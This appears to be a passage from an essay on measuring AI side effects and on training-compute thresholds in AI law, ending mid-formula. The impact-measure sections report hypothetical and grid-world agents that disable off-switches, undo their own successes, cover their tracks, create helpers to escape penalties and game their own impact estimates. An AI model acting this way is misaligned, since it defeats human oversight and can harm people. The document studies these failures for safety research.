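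Comparing probabilities instead of outcomes removes much of this problem. *The mathematics of reduced impact*, an early forum post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, proposes estimating how likely each outcome is with and without the agent, then taking the difference. Suppose a hurricane will hit one of 100 towns, all equally likely. If the agent's movements change the weather unpredictably, there is a 99% chance that the hurricane hits a different town than it would have otherwise. But each town's probability is 1% either way, so the difference is zero. If the agent steers the hurricane towards one town, that town's probability rises from 1% to nearly 100%, and the penalty is large.

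The penalty now depends on what the agent can predict. A commenter on Armstrong's post imagined an AI whose answer of "yes" to a question makes the reader sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. If the AI foresaw all this, it could reduce its measured impact by destroying Florida itself. Another commenter replied that enough random inputs make a chaotic system equally unpredictable whatever the AI does, so even a perfect forecaster would see no change in the odds. That seems right for weather months ahead, but it is less reassuring for effects that a better forecaster could trace.

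Yudkowsky also worries that an agent might release a poison as long as it doesn't know who will be hurt. If the poison kills one random person in a population of a million, each person's risk rises by only one in a million. A measure that looks at people one at a time would barely register this, so someone has to choose variables that capture the harm, such as the total number of deaths.

### Billions of variables

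Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, try to make the choice of variables matter less by using a vast number of them. Their agent maximizes $U = u - \mu R$, where $u$ is a task score with an upper limit, $R$ is the impact penalty and $\mu$ is its weight. To measure impact, they compare the world in which the AI is switched on with one in which it never was. They suggest giving the second world a definite probability by sending the start signal through an unstable gas with a tiny chance of blocking it.

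The variables can be almost anything, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the South Pole at night, the rotation of Jupiter's moon Io and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. If $V$ is the complete list of their values, one version of the penalty is

$$R = \max_v \left|P(V = v \mid \text{on}) - P(V = v \mid \text{off})\right|$$

The hope is that no AI could take over the world without disturbing some of these variables. The variables can't include the AI's own electricity use, because that would reveal whether the AI was on. They can include the surrounding county's electricity use if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation. An energy budget, by contrast, measures only the AI's own use.

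Taking the maximum over single combinations of values seems a mistake, though, when there are many variables. Suppose one variable records whether a city exists and 39 others are as unpredictable as coin flips. If the AI destroys the city, no single combination changes in probability by more than $2^{-39}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-12}$. Adding up the differences over all combinations would fix this. Armstrong and Levinstein allow for other formulas.

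### Choosing the baseline

Every version needs a baseline world against which the agent compares the results of its actions. If the baseline is the world as it was at the start, the agent is penalized for changes it didn't cause, even the movement of a clock's hands, so it has a reason to stop people from changing things.

If the baseline is the world in which the agent never acted, the agent has a reason to undo its own successes. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the death rate where it would have been. It might also build a weather-control system so that its later actions cause less disturbance. Two AIs that back each other up could both escape the penalty, because each would predict that the other would complete the task if it did nothing, and so conclude that its own actions made almost no difference.

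*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) instead compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Its example is a robot that earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt. If the baseline is what would have happened had the robot never acted, the robot collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break. Under the paper's baseline, it has no reason to do this, because leaving the vase alone incurs no penalty.

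But it is sometimes useful for an agent to undo the effects of its actions. Lindner and colleagues discuss a robot that opens the front door to go shopping, which lets in wind that will knock over a vase unless the robot closes the door. Under the moment-by-moment baseline, the robot is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it, so the penalty gives it no reason to do so. No version of the inaction baseline is safe for a car on a motorway, because doing nothing means a crash.

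### When the agent revises its physics

A penalty summed over atoms also depends on the agent continuing to model the world as atoms. Yudkowsky points out that the penalty could fall to zero for every action once an AI concludes that the world consists of quarks. In some quantum descriptions, every action would instead count as changing everything. Either way, the AI could behave well in training, while its model of the world is simple, but the penalty could stop restraining it later, when it is more capable. He considers a general measure of distance that would work for atoms, quarks or fields, but nobody has written one down.

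Armstrong and Levinstein's variables are somewhat more robust, since they can define a stock price as the signal on a particular wire, regardless of what wires turn out to be made of. Naiff and Goel add that an agent could lower its penalty by altering its own model of the world so that it estimated a small impact. They found little research on either problem.

### Entropy

Armstrong and Levinstein treat a difference that disappears into entropy as a sign that an action was harmless. Their example is a nineteenth-century Londoner who left no record. If nobody today could tell from all the evidence whether that person existed, the person's impact was very low. This counts against using entropy to measure impact, which might otherwise seem better than using displacement because entropy doesn't depend on where each molecule goes.

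To turn this into a number, they imagine an ideal observer using data about the world, perhaps 50 years later, to work out whether the AI was ever on. They ask what fraction of the data the observer would need before the evidence favoured one answer by more than ten to one. A larger fraction means a lower impact. They give the fraction itself as the penalty $R$, which would reward conspicuous effects, so the sign seems to be reversed. A weakness of the measure is that an agent can also become undetectable by covering its tracks.

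An entropy budget would penalize changes that Armstrong and Levinstein regard as harmless. When warm air mixes with cold, entropy rises because the difference between them disappears. However, an AI that copied itself onto thousands of computers would leave lasting traces while giving off very little heat. Entropy also doesn't measure the value of what is lost, since burning an unpublished manuscript releases as much heat as burning the same weight of blank paper.

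*Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) uses entropy only as inspiration. It trains a neural network to assign a number to each state of an environment, so that changes in the number indicate which steps are hard to reverse. This is closer to what a designer wants, but the number is not a physical quantity that an instrument could measure.

### A kettle and a password

Heating a litre of water from 20 to 100 °C takes about 335 kJ. Even if the phones and routers that carry a stolen 12-character password (96 bits) use a whole joule, heating the water takes about 335,000 times as much energy. The water cools within a few hours, but by then the password's owner may have lost their savings.

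Entropy gives the same ranking, because at a fixed temperature an entropy budget is a heat budget divided by that temperature. Once the kettle's heat has spread into a room at 20 °C (293 K), the room's entropy has risen by about $335{,}000 / 293 \approx 1{,}140$ joules per kelvin, compared with 0.003 for the password.

Measuring how far atoms move works no better. Boiling stirs some $10^{26}$ atoms through several centimetres, while the message moves little more than electrons. A measure that also counted later consequences would include whatever the thief does with the money, but it would also include changes to the weather, which would be far larger than the other effects of either act. Armstrong and Levinstein's approach can distinguish the two acts if its variables include the victim's account balance, but it then succeeds because someone chose a variable that matters to people.

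Lindner and colleagues give an industrial version of the problem, in which an AI runs a chemical plant and receives a penalty for each kilogram of waste. The AI may pick a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen. Increasing the penalty doesn't correct this choice and eventually shuts the plant down.

### Attainable utility preservation

*Towards a New Impact Measure*, a 2018 forum post by Alexander Turner, argues that impact isn't about particle positions at all. An action has a large impact if it greatly changes the ability to achieve goals. Turner and colleagues' method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), builds this into the agent's reward. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, which needn't have anything to do with the task. For each one, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the score the agent could expect on goal $i$ if it took action $a$ in situation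 $s$ and then pursued that goal as well as possible. With $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, the agent maximizes

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

The absolute value penalizes the agent for becoming more capable as well as less. Turner and colleagues included it because an agent that expects someone to switch it off can achieve more by disabling the switch than by doing nothing, and a penalty on losses alone would not count that gain.

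Suppose a household robot has three auxiliary goals, each worth 10 points if the robot can still achieve it. Washing the dishes takes 300 kJ, tidying the house takes 200 kJ, and paying the bills takes almost no energy but needs money in the bank. The robot can boil a kettle using mains power or its own 500 kJ battery, which it can't recharge until tomorrow. It could also send the household's banking password to a thief, who empties the account at once.

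| Action | Energy | Dishes | Tidying | Bills | Penalty at $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Boil from the mains | 335 kJ | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Boil from the battery | 335 kJ | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.67 |
| Send the password | 1 J | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.33 |

If a cup of tea is worth 0.5, the robot should boil the water using mains power but not the battery. The heat is the same either way, but only the battery's energy is scarce, and AUP counts a joule only if it was needed for some other goal.

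Free energy still matters a lot at larger scales, because nearly every goal needs some. In Turner's post, making a single paperclip is low impact because plenty of energy remains for other things. Turning the planet into paperclips is high impact partly because "you'll never get the (free) energy back". The agent would also be penalized for seizing a power station, since that would make many goals easier for it to achieve. Turner suggests a physical unit of impact, the effect of a device that uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip. The designer would set the agent's budget as a multiple of that unit.

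### Tests in small worlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five simple grid worlds, with 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals. The full version passed all five tests. Changing one design choice at a time caused the expected failures. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent blocked a pallet that was already on its way to a person. When the baseline was what would have happened if the agent had never acted, it rescued a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back. When the agent was penalized only for losing abilities, it disabled its off-switch.

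As few as five random goals were enough to prevent side effects, which suggests that the abilities to achieve different goals are closely linked. Such links are more likely in a small grid, where almost every goal depends on being able to move around. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports similarly cautious behaviour in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules.

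The tests also exposed a problem with delayed effects. In the off-switch test, staying on forever is worth 250 points to an agent whose auxiliary goal is to stay on. If it disables the switch now, it can get all 250. If it does nothing, it can still disable the switch on its next move and get 249. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore based on a difference of 1, although the difference between staying on and shutting down is about 250. Turner and colleagues propose comparing the two choices after several further steps of doing nothing. Lindner and colleagues object that this misjudges any action that needs a follow-up, because the comparison assumes the agent does nothing afterward. An agent that jumps, for example, couldn't plan its landing.

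### Objections to AUP

AUP measures the agent's abilities as a stand-in for ours. If the robot sends the thief a stranger's password, all three of its goals remain achievable and the penalty is zero. Adding a goal that involves the stranger's account would fix this case, but the designer would again have to list what matters. Lindner and colleagues regard the choice of suitable goals as an open problem. Turner's best reply is to use random goals, but this works only if most harms also interfere with many unrelated goals, which a quiet theft might not do.

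Naiff and Goel explain that an agent can escape a penalty on gaining power by creating an independent helper, because the penalty counts only what the agent itself can do. A penalty on losing abilities is harder to escape this way. Measures based on the state of the world don't have this gap, because they count a change in, say, Dhaka's air pressure no matter who causes it.

Turner's post lists other ways an agent could cheat, such as delaying effects until after the period the penalty covers, or building a device that makes the agent's abilities look unchanged. Turner proposes penalizing any action that doesn't bring the agent closer to its main goal than doing nothing would. This would rule out many tricks whose only purpose is to lower the penalty, though Turner concedes the rule may be too strict.

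The designer also has to set $\lambda$. In the grid worlds, reaching the goal ended the episode and reduced every auxiliary score to zero, for a penalty of exactly $\lambda$. The reward for finishing was 1, so an agent with $\lambda$ above 1 never finished. Turner and colleagues suggest starting high and lowering $\lambda$ until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein had already warned that this may not be safe, because a designer could make a million adjustments with no result and find that the next one leads straight to dangerous behaviour.

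Two recent proposals try to avoid choosing a fixed $\lambda$. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks five goals so that success at the task can't compensate for a safety failure. Deferring to a human comes first, and a version of AUP based on the agent's beliefs comes fourth, just above the task. Nayebi proves that such an agent defers to its human in a simple one-step game, but acknowledges that learning the five goals accurately remains difficult.

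*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller AI models, and raises $\lambda$ after each violation. If the designer accepts violations 5% of the time, one violation raises $\lambda$ by as much as 19 safe actions lower it. In programming tasks, the method kept violations close to the chosen rate, even with a deliberately misaligned agent. But it raises $\lambda$ only after a violation, so it offers little protection against an irreversible first mistake.

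### Side effects of language-model agents

Agents built on language models mostly act through files and messages, so their side effects tend to involve little physical change, even when they matter. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied agents that do each other favours which can harm a team that isn't present. In cases designed as traps, penalizing harmful favours cut the rate of harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also became less helpful, granting 70.5% of favours instead of 77.5%. Feedback that identified exactly which code had broken something helped agents keep granting favours in safer ways. Both methods required the researchers to know what harm to look for.

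*Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) tests whether agents recognize when they shouldn't look at something. In some of its simulated worlds, reading a piece of information permanently removes an option the agent needs. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes sorting agents' actions by whether anyone can reverse them. Such a read would count as irreversible, although it uses about as much energy as any other read.

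## Training compute as a legal threshold

An impact measure works only if someone has chosen variables that capture the harm. Legislators have mostly avoided that choice by basing rules on training compute, which describes how a developer made a model rather than what the model does. The European Union, California and New York all use training compute to decide which models or companies have extra duties. In 2026 a dispute began over whether an American federal law should do the same, and what the threshold should be.

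### Counting the operations

For a language model, the usual estimate of training compute is

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data. The six comes from the way training works. To predict a token, the computer multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. It then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, and this takes about four more.

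A model with 200 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens therefore needs

$$6 \times (2 \times 10^{11}) \times (4 \times 10^{13}) = 4.8 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

That is nearly five times the European threshold of $10^{25}$ and about half the $10^{26}$ used in California and New York. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives $3.8 \times 10^{25}$, the same as the budget Meta reported.

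$N$ counts only the parameters active for each token, as in the *Beam* report's calculation. If the 200-billion-parameter model activated only 20 billion parameters per token, its training would take $4.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. That is below the European threshold, though the model would take up the same space on disk.

An inspector can check a developer's estimate of training compute against the hardware. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations per second, would need 69 days to do $4.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. If the data centre's records show the same chips working on the model for 150 days, the developer would need to explain the difference.

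Heim and Koessler note that there is no standard way to measure training compute, but they don't think the details matter much, because the compute used in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 10% difference in measurement equals 25 days of growth. The choice of which training stages to include can change the total by much more than 10%.

### Which stages count

Published estimates of training compute usually cover only the final pretraining run, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The estimates leave out test runs and everything after pretraining, such as fine-tuning on a smaller set of chosen examples.

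Recital 111, in the explanatory preamble to the EU's AI Act, counts all computation intended to improve a model before its release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material written by other models). According to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026), California's law also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It covers both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer can't avoid the law by changing the number format.

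Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining compute toward the threshold, even though they accept that later improvements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. They point out that scaling laws describe pretraining. Fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the total, and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. It also happens repeatedly, often at other companies, so someone would have to keep recalculating the total.

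The claim that later training stages use little compute is outdated. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had run reinforcement learning at the scale of pretraining. If the law counts only one of two similarly sized stages, the official total is about half the compute used. Heim and Koessler's practical objection to counting later stages still holds, since a model could cross the threshold months after release just because its developer kept training it.

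Synthetic data shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose a developer has a large model with a trillion active parameters write 10 trillion tokens, at two operations per parameter for each token. It then trains a 50-billion-parameter model on the result:

$$\text{writing the data: } 2 \times 10^{12} \times 10^{13} = 2 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

$$\text{training on it: } 6 \times (5 \times 10^{10}) \times 10^{13} = 3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

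The small model's training compute is well below the European threshold if only its own training counts, but more than twice the threshold if generating its training data counts too. The broader total seems the better guide here, because much of what the small model learned came from the large one. But it's harder to check, because an inspector would have to find out which machines generated the data, possibly at another company, and how much of their computation was for this model.

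The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 generally treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with $4.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, the threshold would be $1.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, far more than an ordinary business would use to adapt a model to its needs.

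### From an executive order to state laws

The first compute threshold to take effect was in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required companies to tell the government about models they had trained, or planned to train, with more than $10^{26}$ operations. They also had to report how they protected the model's parameters from theft and what their safety tests had found. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was $10^{23}$ operations. President Trump revoked the order on returning to office in January 2025.

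Two other American attempts to set a compute threshold also failed. California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and questioned whether regulation should depend on the cost and size of a computation at all. The AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule from the last days of the Biden administration, placed controls on models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025.

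The main laws with a known compute line, as of December 2026, are these:

| Law | Compute line | Revenue test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $10^{25}$ | None | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect against theft and hacking |
| California's SB 53 | $10^{26}$ | Over $500 million a year for the full duties | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
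| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | $10^{26}$ | Over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |

Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models once its training compute passes $10^{25}$ FLOP. The provider can try to rebut this presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below this threshold that it considers equally capable. The provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after the model crosses the threshold or the provider learns that it will. A lower threshold, $10^{23}$ FLOP, helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose. According to Rijo, the Commission's guidelines apply this lower threshold to models that generate text, images or video.

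**California's SB 53** has been in force since January 2026. A company that trains a model above the compute threshold is a "frontier developer", and it becomes a "large frontier developer" if its annual revenue also exceeds $500 million. All frontier developers must publish basic information about each new frontier model, but only large ones need a safety framework, a public document that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The law defines catastrophic risks by their consequences, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and not by the amount of compute used.

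The amended version of **New York's RAISE Act**, signed in March 2026, has the same compute threshold and revenue figure. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million.

**Illinois's SB 315** also starts in 2027 and covers the same large frontier developers. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, beginning in 2028. An audit is a much heavier duty than publishing a framework, so it matters more whether the law covers the right companies.

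A company offering the model of $4.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in Europe would have to notify the Commission and carry out the evaluations, whether it earned $5 million a year or $50 billion. The model would not count as a frontier model in California or New York, however much its developer earned.

### The case for a compute line

Defenders of compute thresholds want to use them only as a first filter. Regulators need some way to choose which models to examine, and defenders argue that other ways are worse.

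Training compute is used as a legal threshold in large part because a developer can know the total before training starts, as Meta did with Llama 3. Tests of dangerous capabilities need a model to test, and the number of users is unknown until after release. Heim and Koessler therefore rule out both as an initial filter, though they accept that capability tests are a better guide to risk. Early notice is useful because a model may already be in internal use, or may be stolen, before anyone outside the developer has tested it.

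Compute is also somewhat related to what a model can do. Prediction error falls fairly smoothly with more compute, but practical abilities can appear suddenly, according to the Institute for Law and AI's article. Early versions of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance rose well above chance at about $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. Some researchers argue that such jumps come from scoring answers only as right or wrong, which hides gradual progress. The article responds that whether an answer is right is often what matters. Either way, a developer making a much larger model than before has reason to check it for abilities that nobody predicted. This reasoning supports testing models that are large for their time, which a fixed compute threshold eventually fails to distinguish from other models.

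The cost of compute helps keep small developers below the legal threshold. At the speeds assumed earlier, $10^{26}$ FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours. At an assumed but plausible price of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $140 million, which few universities or young companies could afford. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made a similar point when it endorsed SB 53 in 2025, praising the bill for focusing on large companies and exempting startups. A run of $10^{25}$ FLOP costs only about $14 million, so the cost of compute alone does not keep every startup below a threshold at that level.

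Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article written after Newsom's veto, argues that replacing thresholds with direct tests of every model would hurt startups most, because the tests are slow and expensive. It also argues that few companies are likely to hide a training run, because a developer would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars and then lie to the government about it, with a good chance of getting caught.

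A compute threshold reduces the cost of testing but can miss dangerous models. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, 10 of them dangerous, and thorough testing costs $1 million per model. Testing them all would cost $1 billion. A threshold that selects 50 models, including nine of the dangerous ones, cuts the cost to $50 million and misses one dangerous model. Few people would object unless that model could do enormous damage. If better training methods put five more of the dangerous models below the threshold, testing 50 models still costs $50 million but misses six of the ten. The case for a threshold depends on how often better training methods put dangerous models below it, and evidence from 2026 suggests that this happens often.

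Defenders of compute thresholds disagree about what to do as conditions change. Transformer suggests setting the threshold just above the largest existing models, testing any model that crosses it, and raising it again if the tests find nothing dangerous. This would keep the number of regulated companies small, but it works only for the first appearance of a dangerous ability. The article explicitly sets aside what happens when smaller models later acquire the same ability.

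Heim and Koessler give better algorithms as a reason to lower the threshold, and evidence that models just above it are harmless, or growth in the number of modest companies that can afford to cross it, as reasons to raise it. The right level also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can withstand an attack. Training logs don't record any of these factors, so a regulator needs good information and the legal power to act on it to keep the threshold up to date.

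Compute might affect legal decisions even where no statute mentions it. The Institute for Law and AI's article suggests that a court could treat a very large training run as evidence that the developer should have foreseen harm. That seems reasonable as one piece of evidence, but a small run would be much weaker evidence that harm was unforeseeable.

### How many models cross each line

A threshold that covers a handful of models when it becomes law may cover hundreds a few years later. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast this increase. They projected that the total compute devoted to AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold, with three times as much weight on the lower one. They assumed that 40% of the compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

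Kumar and Manning then divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, about 90% of it had gone to models within a factor of ten of the largest, and earlier years were similar. They assumed that this pattern would continue and that the largest run would take between 5% and 50% of each year's total. Within each size range, they drew models at random until they had used up that range's share of the compute, then counted how many models were above each threshold.

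| | Above $10^{25}$ FLOP | Above $10^{26}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly available models, April 2025 | About 30 | 2 |
| Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 165 | 81 |
| 90% interval for the end of 2028 | 103–306 | 45–148 |

In 2025, about fifteen times as many models exceeded $10^{25}$ FLOP as exceeded $10^{26}$, so the higher threshold excluded nearly all the models that the lower one covered. The ratio is forecast to fall to two by the end of 2028, when the higher threshold would exclude only half of them. Choosing the higher threshold would therefore delay the growth in a regulator's workload by a few years but not prevent it.

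Later counts are consistent with the forecast but are only weak evidence for it. Rijo reports that Epoch AI had found 33 models at or above $10^{25}$ FLOP by June 2025, from 12 developers, with far fewer above $10^{26}$. Steady growth from the forecast's starting count of 30 would produce close to 33 in two months. But this isn't independent evidence, because Kumar and Manning also took their starting counts from Epoch AI. If the counts grew at a constant rate towards their median forecasts, about 65 models would be above $10^{25}$ FLOP and 11 above $10^{26}$ by December 2026.

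The number of models that a law covers will also differ from these figures. The European rules don't apply to a Chinese model that nobody offers in Europe, and they may not cover some image and video generators, but companies that modify large models could have duties of their own. The database includes only notable models, such as those that are widely cited or expensive to train, so it misses others, most of them well below the largest sizes. I trust the direction of the forecast much more than the medians.

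Kumar and Manning also looked at a threshold that moves with the largest training run. A threshold covering every model within a factor of ten of that run would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no strong upward trend. This would suit a regulator with a fixed staff. But a developer would need to know the size of its rivals' runs to know its own duties, and one company's much larger run could release everyone else's models from scrutiny without making any of them safer.

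### The dispute over a federal line at $10^{25}$

Anthropic supported SB 53, which set its threshold at $10^{26}$ operations. Less than a year later, Anthropic (2026) proposed a federal threshold ten times lower in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June. The proposal would cover developers whose models took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP to train and who either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

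The duties would go well beyond those in SB 53. Developers would test for biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and automated research that makes the other three dangers worse. They would publish a risk report every six months and certify each year that they had followed their own safety framework. Within six months of the law's enactment, they would have to bring in an independent evaluator. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June 2026 that transparency laws had been right for an earlier stage but that the risks had now arrived, and he compared the regulation he wanted to aircraft regulation.

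Anthropic says it based the compute figure on its understanding of how much training a potentially dangerous model needs, but the framework doesn't give the evidence for this. The framework acknowledges that the necessary compute may fall, and suggests reviewing the criteria annually and perhaps later adopting a threshold based on capabilities.

The argument became public in October, when Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, described the draft as translating the framework's ideas into legislative language.

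David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the compute threshold the next day. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether $10^{25}$ is still the frontier. He thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but expected the bill as written to "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

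On 30 November, Amodei published another letter calling for federal regulation of all frontier companies, according to Terry (2026), *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. Sacks replied that leading models use around $10^{27}$ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, as EconoTimes reports in *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Rules meant for those models would therefore reach developers of much weaker ones. He argued that rich laboratories would easily absorb the fixed costs of compliance and gain an advantage over smaller rivals.

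Sacks's point about fixed costs is sound, and Anthropic is one of the companies that could gain. But the framework has a financial test as well as a compute threshold. A startup could train a model with more than $10^{25}$ operations for roughly $14 million, but it would be exempt until it earned or spent hundreds of millions of dollars more. So would an independent developer who adapted somebody else's model. Sacks's objection would be much stronger if Congress kept the compute threshold and dropped the financial test.

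Sacks's word "eventually" is harder to dismiss. Kumar and Manning's forecast implies that $10^{25}$ will become an ordinary amount of training compute, after which the revenue test would determine almost alone which companies are covered. Many established software companies could then be covered, depending on what counts as revenue from AI. But those companies can afford lawyers and evaluators, and they are not the small rivals he says he wants to protect. Some will also have dealt with the $10^{25}$ threshold already, because the European rules apply it to models offered there without a revenue test.

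The hundredfold gap does not hold for every frontier model. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than $10^{26}$ operations to train. For those models, the proposed line is too low by less than a factor of ten, if it is too low at all, and a federal line at $10^{26}$ would have missed them. Sacks is right that $10^{25}$ covers many models that are nowhere near the frontier, but a threshold high enough to exclude them would also exclude some models that are near it.

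AI safety advocates criticized the same draft as too weak, mostly over what happens after a model crosses the threshold. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Anthropic's draft would not require evaluators to be licensed, and they could certify themselves. To block a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. In *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Stanciuc (2026) adds that the danger would have to be imminent and involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

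If the evaluations are lax and the government can rarely act on them, lowering the compute threshold adds paperwork for more companies without making many models safer. A strict regime with a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations could well achieve more than a weak one at $10^{25}$, at least for the models it covers.

Federal pre-emption, the power of Congress to override state laws, makes the choice of threshold more important. Hashim writes that both bills would displace SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as laws on frontier AI. A mistake in the federal threshold would then apply nationwide, and no state law would cover what it missed. The draft also gives the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or to decide what counts as a safe model, so stronger rules would need another act of Congress. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the wording on pre-emption, and Cimino has said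 that states should keep a role in setting evaluator standards and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model.

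## Why training compute comes apart from capability

Whichever number Congress chooses, the compute that developers need for a given ability will keep changing after the law passes. Compute became a proxy for capability because of scaling laws, regularities that researchers found by training models of many sizes. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes the pattern. A model's training loss, its error in predicting text, falls along a power law as the developer adds parameters, data and compute. For training compute $C$ and loss $L$,

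$$L \propto C^{-a}$$

If $a = 0.05$, which is close to what early studies of language models found, ten times the compute lowers the error by 11%, not counting the error that no model can remove.

The law holds only while the methods stay the same. If a new method reaches the same error with a sixth of the compute, then with the original amount of compute it lowers the error by 9%. This is nearly as much as a run ten times larger would lower it, but the FLOP count stays the same.

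In 2022, DeepMind's model Chinchilla did better on most tests than its predecessor, Gopher, with about the same training compute. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives $5.0 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP for Gopher and $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ for Chinchilla. Chinchilla did better because DeepMind had found a better way to divide the compute between parameters and data.

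### Hooker's objection

Sara Hooker, then head of the research laboratory at the AI company Cohere, made an early case against compute thresholds in her July 2024 essay *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a summary of the essay for policymakers, argues that thresholds work in medicine and aviation because good evidence links the measured quantity directly to the harm, as it does for low birth weight. It finds no such evidence linking training compute to risk. Developers can improve a model by removing duplicates from its data, fine-tuning it or giving it tools, with little or no extra training compute.

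Cohere also lists small models that beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 22 times as many. The parameter ratio overstates the problem for a compute threshold, because training compute also depends on the amount of training data. Falcon's developers trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens and Meta trained the small Llama on about 15 trillion, so Falcon took only about five times as much compute. A legal threshold could still fall between the two, covering the weaker model but not the stronger one.

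Cohere objected in the essay that existing models were unlikely to meet the thresholds, so the rules would overlook present risks. That objection has held up poorly, since about 30 models had passed $10^{25}$ FLOP by April 2025. Another objection, that the relationship between compute and capability would keep changing, has held up much better.

### Estimating how fast methods improve

Researchers express algorithmic progress as the yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed level of performance. Measuring it over several years is awkward, because a test hard enough for today's models gives all the old ones a score near zero. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by putting 179 models and 38 tests on one scale. They assumed that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between its ability $A$ and the test's difficulty $d$:

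$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(s\,(A - d)\big)$$

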